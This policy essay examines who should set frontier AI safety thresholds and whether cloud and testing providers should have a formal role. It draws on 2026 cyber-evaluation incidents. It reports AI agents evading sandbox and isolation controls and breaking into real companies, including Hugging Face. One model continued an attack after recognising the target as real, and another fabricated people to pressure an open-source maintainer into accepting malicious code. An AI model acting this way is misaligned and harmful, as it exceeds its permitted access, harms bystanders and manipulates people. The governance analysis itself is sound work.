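# Who should set frontier AI safety objectives: the role of compute and testing providers

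## Safety objectives, the providers, and who decides today

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and only a few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each developer has to decide which harms its models must not cause, how much risk of those harms to accept, and what findings would make it stop training a model or withhold it from the public. These decisions about ends are safety objectives. Developers currently set most of their safety objectives themselves.

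Many frontier AI developers rent computing power from other companies, and many let outside organisations test their models. These compute and testing providers can lose money, data or reputation if a model does harm, yet they have little formal say over how much risk the developer may take. People disagree about whether the providers should have more say, partly because those who argue over "who decides" on AI safety often have different decisions in mind.

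### Four decisions about one threshold

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was preparing a new model, Astra. On 7 August it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the level of hacking ability it labels Critical. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had defined that level more than a year earlier. A model is Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

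OpenAI set a safety objective when it wrote that definition and decided what follows from it. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt its further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls to match that level. If a model reaches High, the level below, OpenAI may keep developing it under tighter security but must have safeguards against misuse in place by release.

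Deciding how to test whether Astra met the definition was a question of method. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that staff ran the model on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and it scored 100%. They worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so they built another test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Experts also tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. Another team could have chosen quite different tests for the same objective.

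Checking compliance means comparing the evidence with the objective. In a post on 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, a first for one of its models, and concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

Enforcing means making the consequence happen. OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. These further steps were partly a response to Astra and partly a response to an incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The large run restarted on 28 August, and OpenAI released Astra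 on 3 September, as announced in its *Safety overview* (2026).

One company made all four decisions, though nothing requires that. A legislature could have set the threshold, a government institute could have picked the tests, an auditor could have compared the results with the rule, and a cloud company could have refused to run the model until the auditor was satisfied.

Setting objectives overlaps with testing. The objective refers to "many" hardened systems, but whoever picks the test targets decides in practice how many that means. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, place the setting of objectives in the planning stage, before anyone identifies or measures a particular risk. They also warn that findings from later stages keep changing the objectives, which makes it hard to treat them as fixed inputs. Any proposal for one body to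 set the objectives and another to run the tests has to account for this.

### Acceptable risk and capability thresholds

Older safety-critical industries tend to state their objectives as risk acceptance criteria, which combine the severity of a harm with its likelihood. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would expect one such failure in a century. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is "broadly acceptable". Risk managers also use the ALARP principle, under which an operator must bring safety risks "as low as reasonably practicable".

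AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These describe what a model can do, and developers treat that ability as a proxy for the risk. OpenAI's definition of Critical includes no probability that anyone will be hurt. The company counts a harm as "severe" if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. But it does not state what likelihood of such harm it would tolerate, and instead requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

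OpenAI's framework does not specify a sufficient refusal rate. It lets OpenAI's staff choose a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard as they prepare a release. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk the model out of its safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and refusal is only one of several layers of protection. But a reader who knows the capability threshold still cannot work out how much risk OpenAI accepted when it released Astra.

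There are decent reasons for working this way. Aviation and nuclear engineers learned from decades of accidents, and there is no comparable record for a model that can attack hardened systems unaided. The likelihood of harm also depends on who gets hold of the model and what they want, which is much harder to estimate than the failure rate of a valve. A company can at least test for an ability before it causes harm. Ziosi and colleagues accept that thresholds can be made more robust, for instance by tying them to quantitative tiers of risk and detailed scenarios. But they object that a threshold based on ability alone leaves out circumstances such as the attackers a society faces, which makes it hard to justify any particular strength of safeguard.

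Another departure from older practice is the use of marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds compared with some baseline. Developers have used various baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must then disclose the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. European transport regulation has a similar principle, that a new system should be no riskier than the best existing one. In AI, according to Ziosi and colleagues, the baseline can drift. If each company measures itself against the others, the total risk can rise even though each step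 looks small.

### Who may change a threshold, and who says it has been crossed

A developer's safety framework sets out its thresholds, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's is unusually clear about who does what. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also assesses the safeguards and recommends whether to go ahead. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, which includes accepting any remaining risk. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the leadership and can review its decisions, and the board can reverse them.

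Changes to the thresholds follow the same process. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the leadership decides. No one outside the company has to agree. This matters for the halt on developing a Critical model, which lasts only until OpenAI determines that it has specified the matching safeguards. In the 2025 text, the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. When it rated Astra Critical in September 2026, it quoted the two conditions in their 2025 wording, two weeks after saying that the framework would have to evolve.

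The rules still had some effect. OpenAI did slow its training, at what it described as great cost. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November 2026, it wrote that it was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. OpenAI adopted this restraint voluntarily.

Anthropic has spread the authority a little more widely. It describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary and has rewritten the policy's central promise. Under the earlier policy, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would have had to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain of safety. Anthropic replaced that trigger with more flexible responses, and one executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing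 ahead". The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, list two more revisions, to its thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

Anthropic is unusual in having a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect directors to the company's board. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the board and the Trust must both approve any decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of changes. Anthropic's management therefore does not have the final say on every decision, but the Trust is part of the company's own governance structure and is neither a supplier nor a tester.

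Across the industry, it is often unclear who holds decision rights. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. (Their title uses "providers" to mean developers.) The median framework scored 18% and the best, Anthropic's, 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the reviewers found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto over steps such as pausing development. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

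The reviewers scored documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. They also used a demanding standard, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But on governance, a company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve would have scored 75%, while the median was 20%. This was the widest such gap in the study, so immature science is unlikely to explain the vagueness about who decides.

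Laws have begun to require safety frameworks, notably in California and the European Union, but developers still write their own thresholds. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have argued for rules that would bind everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed common standards with limits on capability but left open who would enforce them, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom (*Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026).

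### Compute providers and testing providers

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. The companies that supply this capacity differ in how directly they could control a customer's model. Large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle rent out computing power alongside many other services, while specialised operators such as CoreWeave run data centres built mainly for AI. Both operate the machines that run a customer's model, so they could in principle cut it off. Chip suppliers, the largest of which is Nvidia, have less direct control. They usually sell the hardware to cloud and data-centre companies, and once it has shipped, their main leverage is over future orders.

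Some developers own their compute. Google trains its models in its own data centres, largely on chips of its own design, and Meta also builds its own data centres. A rule that gave compute providers a say would, at such a company, give one department a say over another. Microsoft raises a different problem, because it hosts OpenAI's models and also develops its own. Ziosi and colleagues single out Microsoft and Google as both providers and producers of AI, and note that there is no standard way to list who depends on whom in the AI supply chain, or who is responsible for what when one firm's work passes to another.

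Testing providers come in three broad kinds. Non-profit organisations such as METR study what models can do and how they behave. Commercial firms such as Irregular, a security company, sell evaluations. Governments have their own testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Some providers never grade models and only supply the test environment, such as an isolated network for a model to attack. In a newer arrangement, an embedded evaluator's staff work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

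When OpenAI announced its concern about Astra in August, it said it would have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model's capabilities, and would send its testing partners recommended security controls for the riskier work. The testers were to produce evidence about a threshold that OpenAI had written.

ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on managing AI risk, includes suppliers, partners and other third parties among the stakeholders an organisation should identify, but an organisation can identify a stakeholder without giving it any power.

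### Five rungs of a formal role

A formal role is a right that a contract, a charter or a law secures. It can be slight or very large, and the differences are easiest to see as five rungs, here with the Critical threshold as the objective in question:

1. The provider is informed. OpenAI would have to tell the cloud company that hosts Astra, say, that the model had become Critical, or that it meant to redefine the term.
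2. The provider is consulted. OpenAI would have to ask for its opinion before redefining Critical, and could then disregard it.
3. The provider votes. It has a seat on the body that adopts the definition, and the other members can outvote it.
4. The provider can impose a hold. It may suspend a training run, a test or a release for a limited time while a named body decides what to do.
5. The provider sets the objective alone. It writes the definition and the consequence, and the developer has to comply.

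Higher rungs generally give a provider more power over the developer, but they do not automatically include the powers of the rungs below. For example, a tester with one vote in seven could help rewrite the definition of Critical but be unable to delay anything. A cloud company with a hold right could delay Astra's release for a week, but it would have no influence on that definition.

By this measure, OpenAI's framework puts outside testers below the lowest rung. OpenAI will seek independent testing if it deems that a release warrants it and if the testing is available and feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to ask independent experts for an opinion. Testers may well learn a great deal, but only because OpenAI chooses to involve them. Contracts between developers and their suppliers are mostly confidential, so some providers may have rights that no public document shows.

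A provider can also have different levels of authority over different decisions. A tester might be free to choose its methods and required to report its findings, but have no say in whether those findings should stop a release. Anthropic's Trust, though not a provider, has a similar split: its approval of outside reviewers gives it power over who does the checking, but not over the thresholds.

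## What risks compute and testing providers bear

Between April and July 2026, AI models taking hacking tests attacked organisations that had no part in the tests, and often got into their systems. Providers suffered some of the resulting losses and caused others. The attacks had three separate origins, though some news coverage treated them as one event. Irregular, a commercial testing firm, ran tests for four developers in an environment that should have had no internet connection but did. OpenAI's agents got out of a test that OpenAI was running itself and broke into Hugging Face. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access, and some of them used it to target real people.

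### The tests run with Irregular

Irregular builds simulated company networks and measures how well AI models can attack them. In a capture-the-flag test, a model has to break into a machine on the simulated network and retrieve hidden information, the "flag". Developers switch off some of a model's safeguards for such tests to learn what the model could do without them. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, typically within 48 to 72 hours.

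After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its own hacking tests in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude broke into a real organisation, spread over six runs, or about one run in 23,500. All three involved Irregular's environment.

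Four of the six runs hit the same company. Irregular had invented a name for the fictional target that matched a real web domain. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It continued even after identifying the company as real in its written reasoning. In another run, Claude published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials taken from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, a model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it had identified the target as real. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

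Anthropic and Irregular each set up part of the test. Irregular wrote the scenario and chose the target's name. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but did not limit where it could look for the flag. Anthropic attributes the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and says either side could have caught the problem by checking the connections before the tests or watching the logs during them.

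In a post on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described its own case as a misconfiguration in the testing environment. Its model attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional target, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular told OpenAI that it had found no impact beyond the site's own data.

Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, but Google did not confirm this until September. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, the model guessed a password at a company that shared the fictional target's name and entered the other two companies' systems with credentials it had found in public online repositories. Google said that Gemini had stopped itself each time before doing further damage. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*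 (2026) reported that Google also said it had not needed to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. Meta disclosed one breached company and said that its model had neither escaped a secure environment nor carried out an advanced attack.

Irregular regards all of this as one underlying issue, which began with a single scenario about a malicious employee. Its engineers had checked the invented name but missed the real domain, which Irregular attributes to "human oversight". The problem appeared in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run, so it was hard to spot among logs already full of simulated attacks.

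Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause does not make several break-ins a single incident. He also thought readers could misunderstand Irregular's assurance that it had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems. Irregular's customers are the AI developers, and the companies that lost data were not among them.

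Irregular has not published the total number of breached organisations. The four developers' disclosures add up to eight, excluding a fourth incident that Anthropic reported later. But Irregular acknowledges that different developers' models attacked the same domain, so the number of distinct victims is probably smaller.

News of the problem also spread slowly. Anthropic found its incidents itself and told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all four developers knew by the end of the month but disclosed the problem separately over seven weeks, with Google last.

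### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI alone set the goal and the limits of the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. It was running several models with reduced safeguards on 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on these tasks got around the controls meant to keep them offline and apart from one another, and searched other companies' systems for solutions.

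OpenAI's agents first took over an application on Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for later attacks. Modal's technology chief confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that the application belonged to a customer who had left it open to anyone on the internet. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* insisted that the company's platform had not been breached and that no other customer had been harmed. OpenAI has since reported that the agents accessed four accounts on four outside services, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*.

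Hugging Face lost much more. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents were responsible, reported that intruders had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and taken several credentials. The company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and went to the police. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported that the company later concluded the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets that appeared to be linked to hacking tests.

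OpenAI's agents also harmed OpenAI itself by gaining administrator access to one of its research clusters. The company delayed training runs while it dealt with the consequences.

Neither Hugging Face nor Modal was working for OpenAI on this test. Modal is a compute provider, but in this case it was renting capacity to a customer other than OpenAI.

### AISI's test on the open internet

Unlike in the other cases, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access. In late July, it tested seven models on simulated networks over 122 runs. It set the goal, specified which networks the agents could attack, and let them go online to download tools as a human attacker would. With the developers' agreement, it also disabled the models' misuse filters.

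AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the test's scope, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

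AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it said harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases. The burden was mostly on other people's time. GitHub, which hosts the project, helped remove what the agent had left behind. AISI stopped the related tests and began auditing old ones.

AISI acknowledged its own part. In some runs, errors in the task made it look impossible to solve within the rules. The agents had no instructions about how they could use the internet, and nobody was watching the runs live. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models, and it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". As the testing provider, AISI decided how much risk to accept, and people who had no part in the testing were exposed to that risk.

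### What a provider can lose

A provider can suffer direct damage to its systems or data, though there is little sign of this in the 2026 events. No account describes serious damage to Irregular's systems, and AISI's agents did not try to break into AISI's own systems. The greatest risk of this kind to a compute provider is probably something like the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster. If a developer rented such a cluster, a similar takeover would give agents administrator rights on the provider's machines, possibly near machines that other customers were using.

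Legal liability has so far fallen on the developer. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The state accuses OpenAI of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law, both by misleading the public about safety and by letting its agents into other people's systems. It also argues that the way OpenAI develops and tests models is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a community or a considerable number of people.

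According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation. Bonta's figure of 80 known incidents is OpenAI's own count of the times it lost control of agents during testing, not a count of successful attacks. OpenAI complained that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). By mid-November no court had ruled on either claim.

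The defendants in California's suit are two OpenAI entities and 100 "Does", placeholders for parties the state may add later. The state could in principle add a provider, but it has named none. In August, neither Irregular nor its customers would say whether any of the breached companies was considering legal action, and no suit against Irregular appears to have followed.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in September over the hack of Hugging Face. It wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, and it says it was harmed because it had to divert staff to explain the breach to regulators and the public. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Hugging Face has not joined the suit.

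Regulators, too, have concentrated on OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that a coalition of state attorneys general had demanded answers from the company. Bonta's office served it with an investigative subpoena in October. Testing firms could still face their own inquiries. The Irregular incidents may raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws, but in August The Record could not establish whether any agency was investigating.

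Irregular's clearest loss was to its reputation. It depends on the trust of developers, who give it unreleased models with safeguards switched off. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), one security expert said that keeping the internet out of a test is a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular was also blamed for events it had nothing to do with. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) tied every incident known at the time to Irregular's environment, although OpenAI had run the Hugging Face test itself.

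A testing firm can lose business if its reputation is damaged. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests, and Irregular paused the ones involving OpenAI's models, but both developers said publicly that they would keep working with Irregular. The firm has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. Irregular argues that some tests are less realistic without that access, so it may be selling a weaker product for now.

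### How contracts move the losses

A provider's eventual loss also depends on its contracts, especially their liability caps and indemnities. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. In an indemnity, one party promises to cover the other's losses, for example if an outsider sues.

Suppose a developer pays a testing firm $1 million a year, and their contract caps what either can recover from the other at $1 million. A model in the firm's test environment then breaks into a third party's systems and does $20 million of damage. The third party never signed the contract, so the cap does not limit its claim, and it could sue either company, or both, for the full $20 million.

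If it wins that sum from the testing firm, the outcome depends on the indemnities:

- With no indemnity, the testing firm pays the $20 million. Even if the developer was partly at fault, the cap may stop the firm from recovering more than $1 million.
- If the developer has promised to cover claims that arise from its model's behaviour, and the cap does not apply to that promise, the developer pays.
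- If the testing firm has promised to cover claims that arise from faults in its environment, the loss stays with the firm. Had the stranger sued the developer instead, the firm would have to reimburse the developer, up to whatever cap applied.

In a cloud contract, the developer can promise to cover claims that arise from its use of the machines. If the developer is solvent, the cloud company then bears much less risk than the size of the possible damage suggests, but the promise may be worth very little if the developer goes bankrupt.

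These clauses often depend on what caused the harm, so the developers' wording is relevant. OpenAI described a misconfiguration in the testing environment, which would suggest that Irregular is liable if it had agreed to an indemnity for faults in that environment. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, which could leave the two companies arguing over whose fault it was. Neither the developers nor Irregular mentioned caps or indemnities in their accounts, so outsiders cannot tell who will pay. The answer matters a great deal to a firm of Irregular's size. ITPro reports that investors valued it at $450 million in 2025, when it raised $80 million.

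Contracts also don't compensate for every loss. An indemnity can cover a testing firm's legal bills, but it can't restore developers' trust in the firm. The companies that Claude and Gemini broke into had no contract with anyone involved.

### The argument from risk-bearing

Hugging Face had an obvious grievance against OpenAI, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to ask for damages. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs) reports that he asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what its agents had done and to provide $100 million of computing power for developers and researchers to build new security tools. Neither request was for a say in how much risk OpenAI may take. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request at the time, though it published a long technical report in August.

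The public statements from Modal and Irregular do not ask for that either. But the events suggest an argument that a provider could make. The version below is a reconstruction:

1. When a developer sets its safety objectives, it decides how much risk other parties will bear.
2. Compute and testing providers are among those parties.
3. Anyone who bears a risk that another's decision imposes on them has a claim to a say in that decision.
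4. So providers have a claim to a say in developers' safety objectives.

A "claim" here is a reason in someone's favour that other reasons may outweigh. The third premise closely resembles the all-affected principle in political theory, the idea that everyone a decision affects should have a part in making it.

The 2026 events only partly support the idea that safety objectives determine the risk. Irregular's test went wrong because somebody left a connection open and nobody spotted the real domain. A provider with a vote on OpenAI's definition of Critical could not have prevented that. Other decisions that summer did concern how much risk to accept, such as running models without their usual safeguards or giving them internet access to make tests more realistic. The events therefore support giving providers a say in testing conditions much more strongly than a say in release thresholds.

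Providers bear risk, but the evidence is uneven. Irregular's reputation visibly suffered, while the risk to companies that rent computing power to OpenAI or Anthropic is still mostly hypothetical.

The third premise is the most contentious. A tenant might want to store fireworks in a rented workshop. The landlord could lose the building, so it seems reasonable for the landlord to have a say. But the landlord can ban fireworks in the lease, charge a higher rent or insist on insurance. A landlord who has agreed to the fireworks and taken the money can hardly complain that the tenant imposed the risk. A provider is in a similar position if it knows what the developer is doing and has negotiated a price and an indemnity. If it does not know, this objection to the premise is weaker, because nobody can agree to a risk the other side has hidden. That would at least support a right for providers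 to be informed.

The workshop's neighbours could lose their homes too, and they have no lease to negotiate. If bearing an imposed risk gives the landlord a claim, it gives the neighbours a stronger one. The same is true of the company whose database Claude entered, the owners of the 15 systems that ran its package, and Hugging Face. None of them agreed to the risk, and some did not know what had happened. LASST makes a related complaint. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* quotes it accusing OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". However, LASST is seeking a court order rather than a seat on a committee.

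The argument gives a say to everyone a frontier model might harm, as well as to providers. A legislature or an attorney general might represent that very large group better than a cloud company would. Favouring providers over bystanders therefore requires a further reason, such as what providers know or what they can stop.

The usual remedy for imposed risk is compensation, not a say in how the risk is managed. A pedestrian hit by a lorry can sue the haulage firm, but she has no vote on its safety policy. Compensation works tolerably well for a stolen database. It works much less well for the harms that OpenAI classes as "severe", such as the deaths of thousands of people, because the dead cannot collect and a company cannot pay out more than it has. For these harms, a say beforehand is more useful than a claim afterwards. But most of the victims would again be members of the public, not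 compute and testing providers.

Finally, a provider may create the risk it bears. Irregular picked the name that led several models to a real company, and AISI chose to put its agents online. If bearing a risk gives someone a claim to a say, the people exposed to those choices have a claim to a say in how testers work. Developers are among them, and OpenAI has begun to use its position. After the incidents, it started reviewing how it agrees the scope of outside tests, including internet access, monitoring and the conditions for stopping. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code was also exposed, but has no contract with AISI through which to seek similar changes.

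## The case for giving compute providers a say

Compute providers can refuse to run a dangerous model before it harms anyone, while the many other people outside the AI company who also bear risk can usually do little until it has. This is probably the best reason to give compute providers a say in a developer's safety objectives.

Compute providers have mostly not made this case in public, so the argument below is a reconstruction. Elon Musk came closest in May 2026, when he claimed a right to take back computing power that his company SpaceX was leasing to Anthropic.

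### Refusal as leverage

The argument starts from the fact that few companies can supply enough chips for a frontier training run. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes a June letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which SpaceX wrote that if Anthropic left, it could easily find other customers "given the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity". A developer that lost a large supplier in such a market would struggle to replace it quickly.

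A cloud company can also act before harm occurs. California sued OpenAI four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A court order might prevent another breach, but it cannot undo the first. A cloud company does not have to prove to a judge that anyone has been hurt before it declines to start a training run. This matters most for harms OpenAI classes as "severe", because compensation for them comes too late.

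Finally, a supply contract can bind a developer without a new law, and it would be harder to rewrite than a safety framework, which a developer can change alone. If OpenAI's cloud contract included the 2025 definition of Critical and required a halt until matching safeguards were in place, OpenAI could still change its framework, but the old definition would apply on the rented machines until the cloud company agreed to amend the contract. A cloud company that wanted the revenue might agree readily.

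AI companies have already agreed to limits on training by contract, without waiting for a legislature. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. The agreement limits the computing power for Microsoft's models if Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The limits are far above what companies used to train the leading models of 2025, and OpenAI did not present them as a safety measure. They also apply to Microsoft, the compute supplier, rather than to OpenAI, the developer.

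A cloud company has also held back a model over safety. In August 2025, Microsoft offered Grok 4, a model made by Musk's AI company xAI, only to selected customers in a private preview. *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025), citing The Verge, attributes this to "ugly" findings from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Microsoft had been less careful earlier that year, when it rushed to offer a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It also could not have stopped xAI from training or releasing Grok 4, because xAI had its own data centre and sold access to the model directly.

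### The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft had more influence over OpenAI, which trained its models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In October 2023, shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft wrote in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* that the two companies had "together defined capability thresholds that act as a trigger to review models". A joint Deployment Safety Board carried out the review before a model's first release or its later use in products.

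The companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them for several frontier models, including GPT-4. Staff documented how they had identified, measured and managed a model's risks, and the board reviewed the documents. Microsoft then separately reviewed the model as part of a finished product, where it could add further safeguards.

So a compute provider helped set one of a developer's safety objectives, the level of capability at which a model needed a joint review. But requiring a review is weaker than requiring a halt. Microsoft did not explain, when it described the board, what finding would block a release, who the members were, how they voted or whether either company had a veto. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a forum post from the time, called the details "opaque".

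Two second-hand accounts give some idea of how the joint board worked in practice. The first appears in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. If this is right, the joint board did not simply approve everything, but OpenAI's directors could not rely on what they heard about its decisions.

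The second episode is worse for OpenAI's board. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, which relays a New Yorker investigation, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Altman did not mention it at a board meeting, and one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally afterwards. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

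Microsoft first denied to the New York Times that the Indian tests had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that they had. It had been testing chatbots in India since late 2020. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the chat feature was based on "earlier models".

The argument for giving compute providers a say assumes that the supplier will restrain the developer. In India, however, Microsoft, the supplier, went ahead with deployment while OpenAI, the developer, urged caution. Besides supplying compute, Microsoft had rights to use OpenAI's models and a search engine to put them in, so it had its own reasons to deploy early. A joint board with no effective way to stop its own members could do little about that.

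It is unclear whether the board still exists. OpenAI's announcement of the October 2025 agreement covers intellectual property, cloud purchases and AGI, but not the board. The companies amended the agreement again in April 2026, and a brief summary, *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026), doesn't mention the board either. The companies may have kept it without mentioning it, but each now has its own capability thresholds and procedure for deployment decisions, which Microsoft sets out in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) and OpenAI in its own framework.

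By Microsoft's account, its part in defining the thresholds roughly amounted to a vote, the third rung. Its role may have been stronger if each company had to consent. The board's reviews might have put Microsoft on the fourth rung if Microsoft could have held up one of OpenAI's releases, but none of these accounts describes it doing so. Microsoft didn't say whether a contract guaranteed the arrangement. If there was no contract, Microsoft had influence only as long as OpenAI was willing to share it, which is less than a formal role.

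### The Colossus lease

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. xAI had built it to train Grok. SpaceX took over xAI in February, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market flotation. Anthropic was therefore renting from a competitor whose chief executive had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier.

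Musk wrote on X that he had a change of heart after spending time with senior Anthropic staff and being impressed by what they did to ensure their model, Claude, was good for humanity. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes him as adding that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

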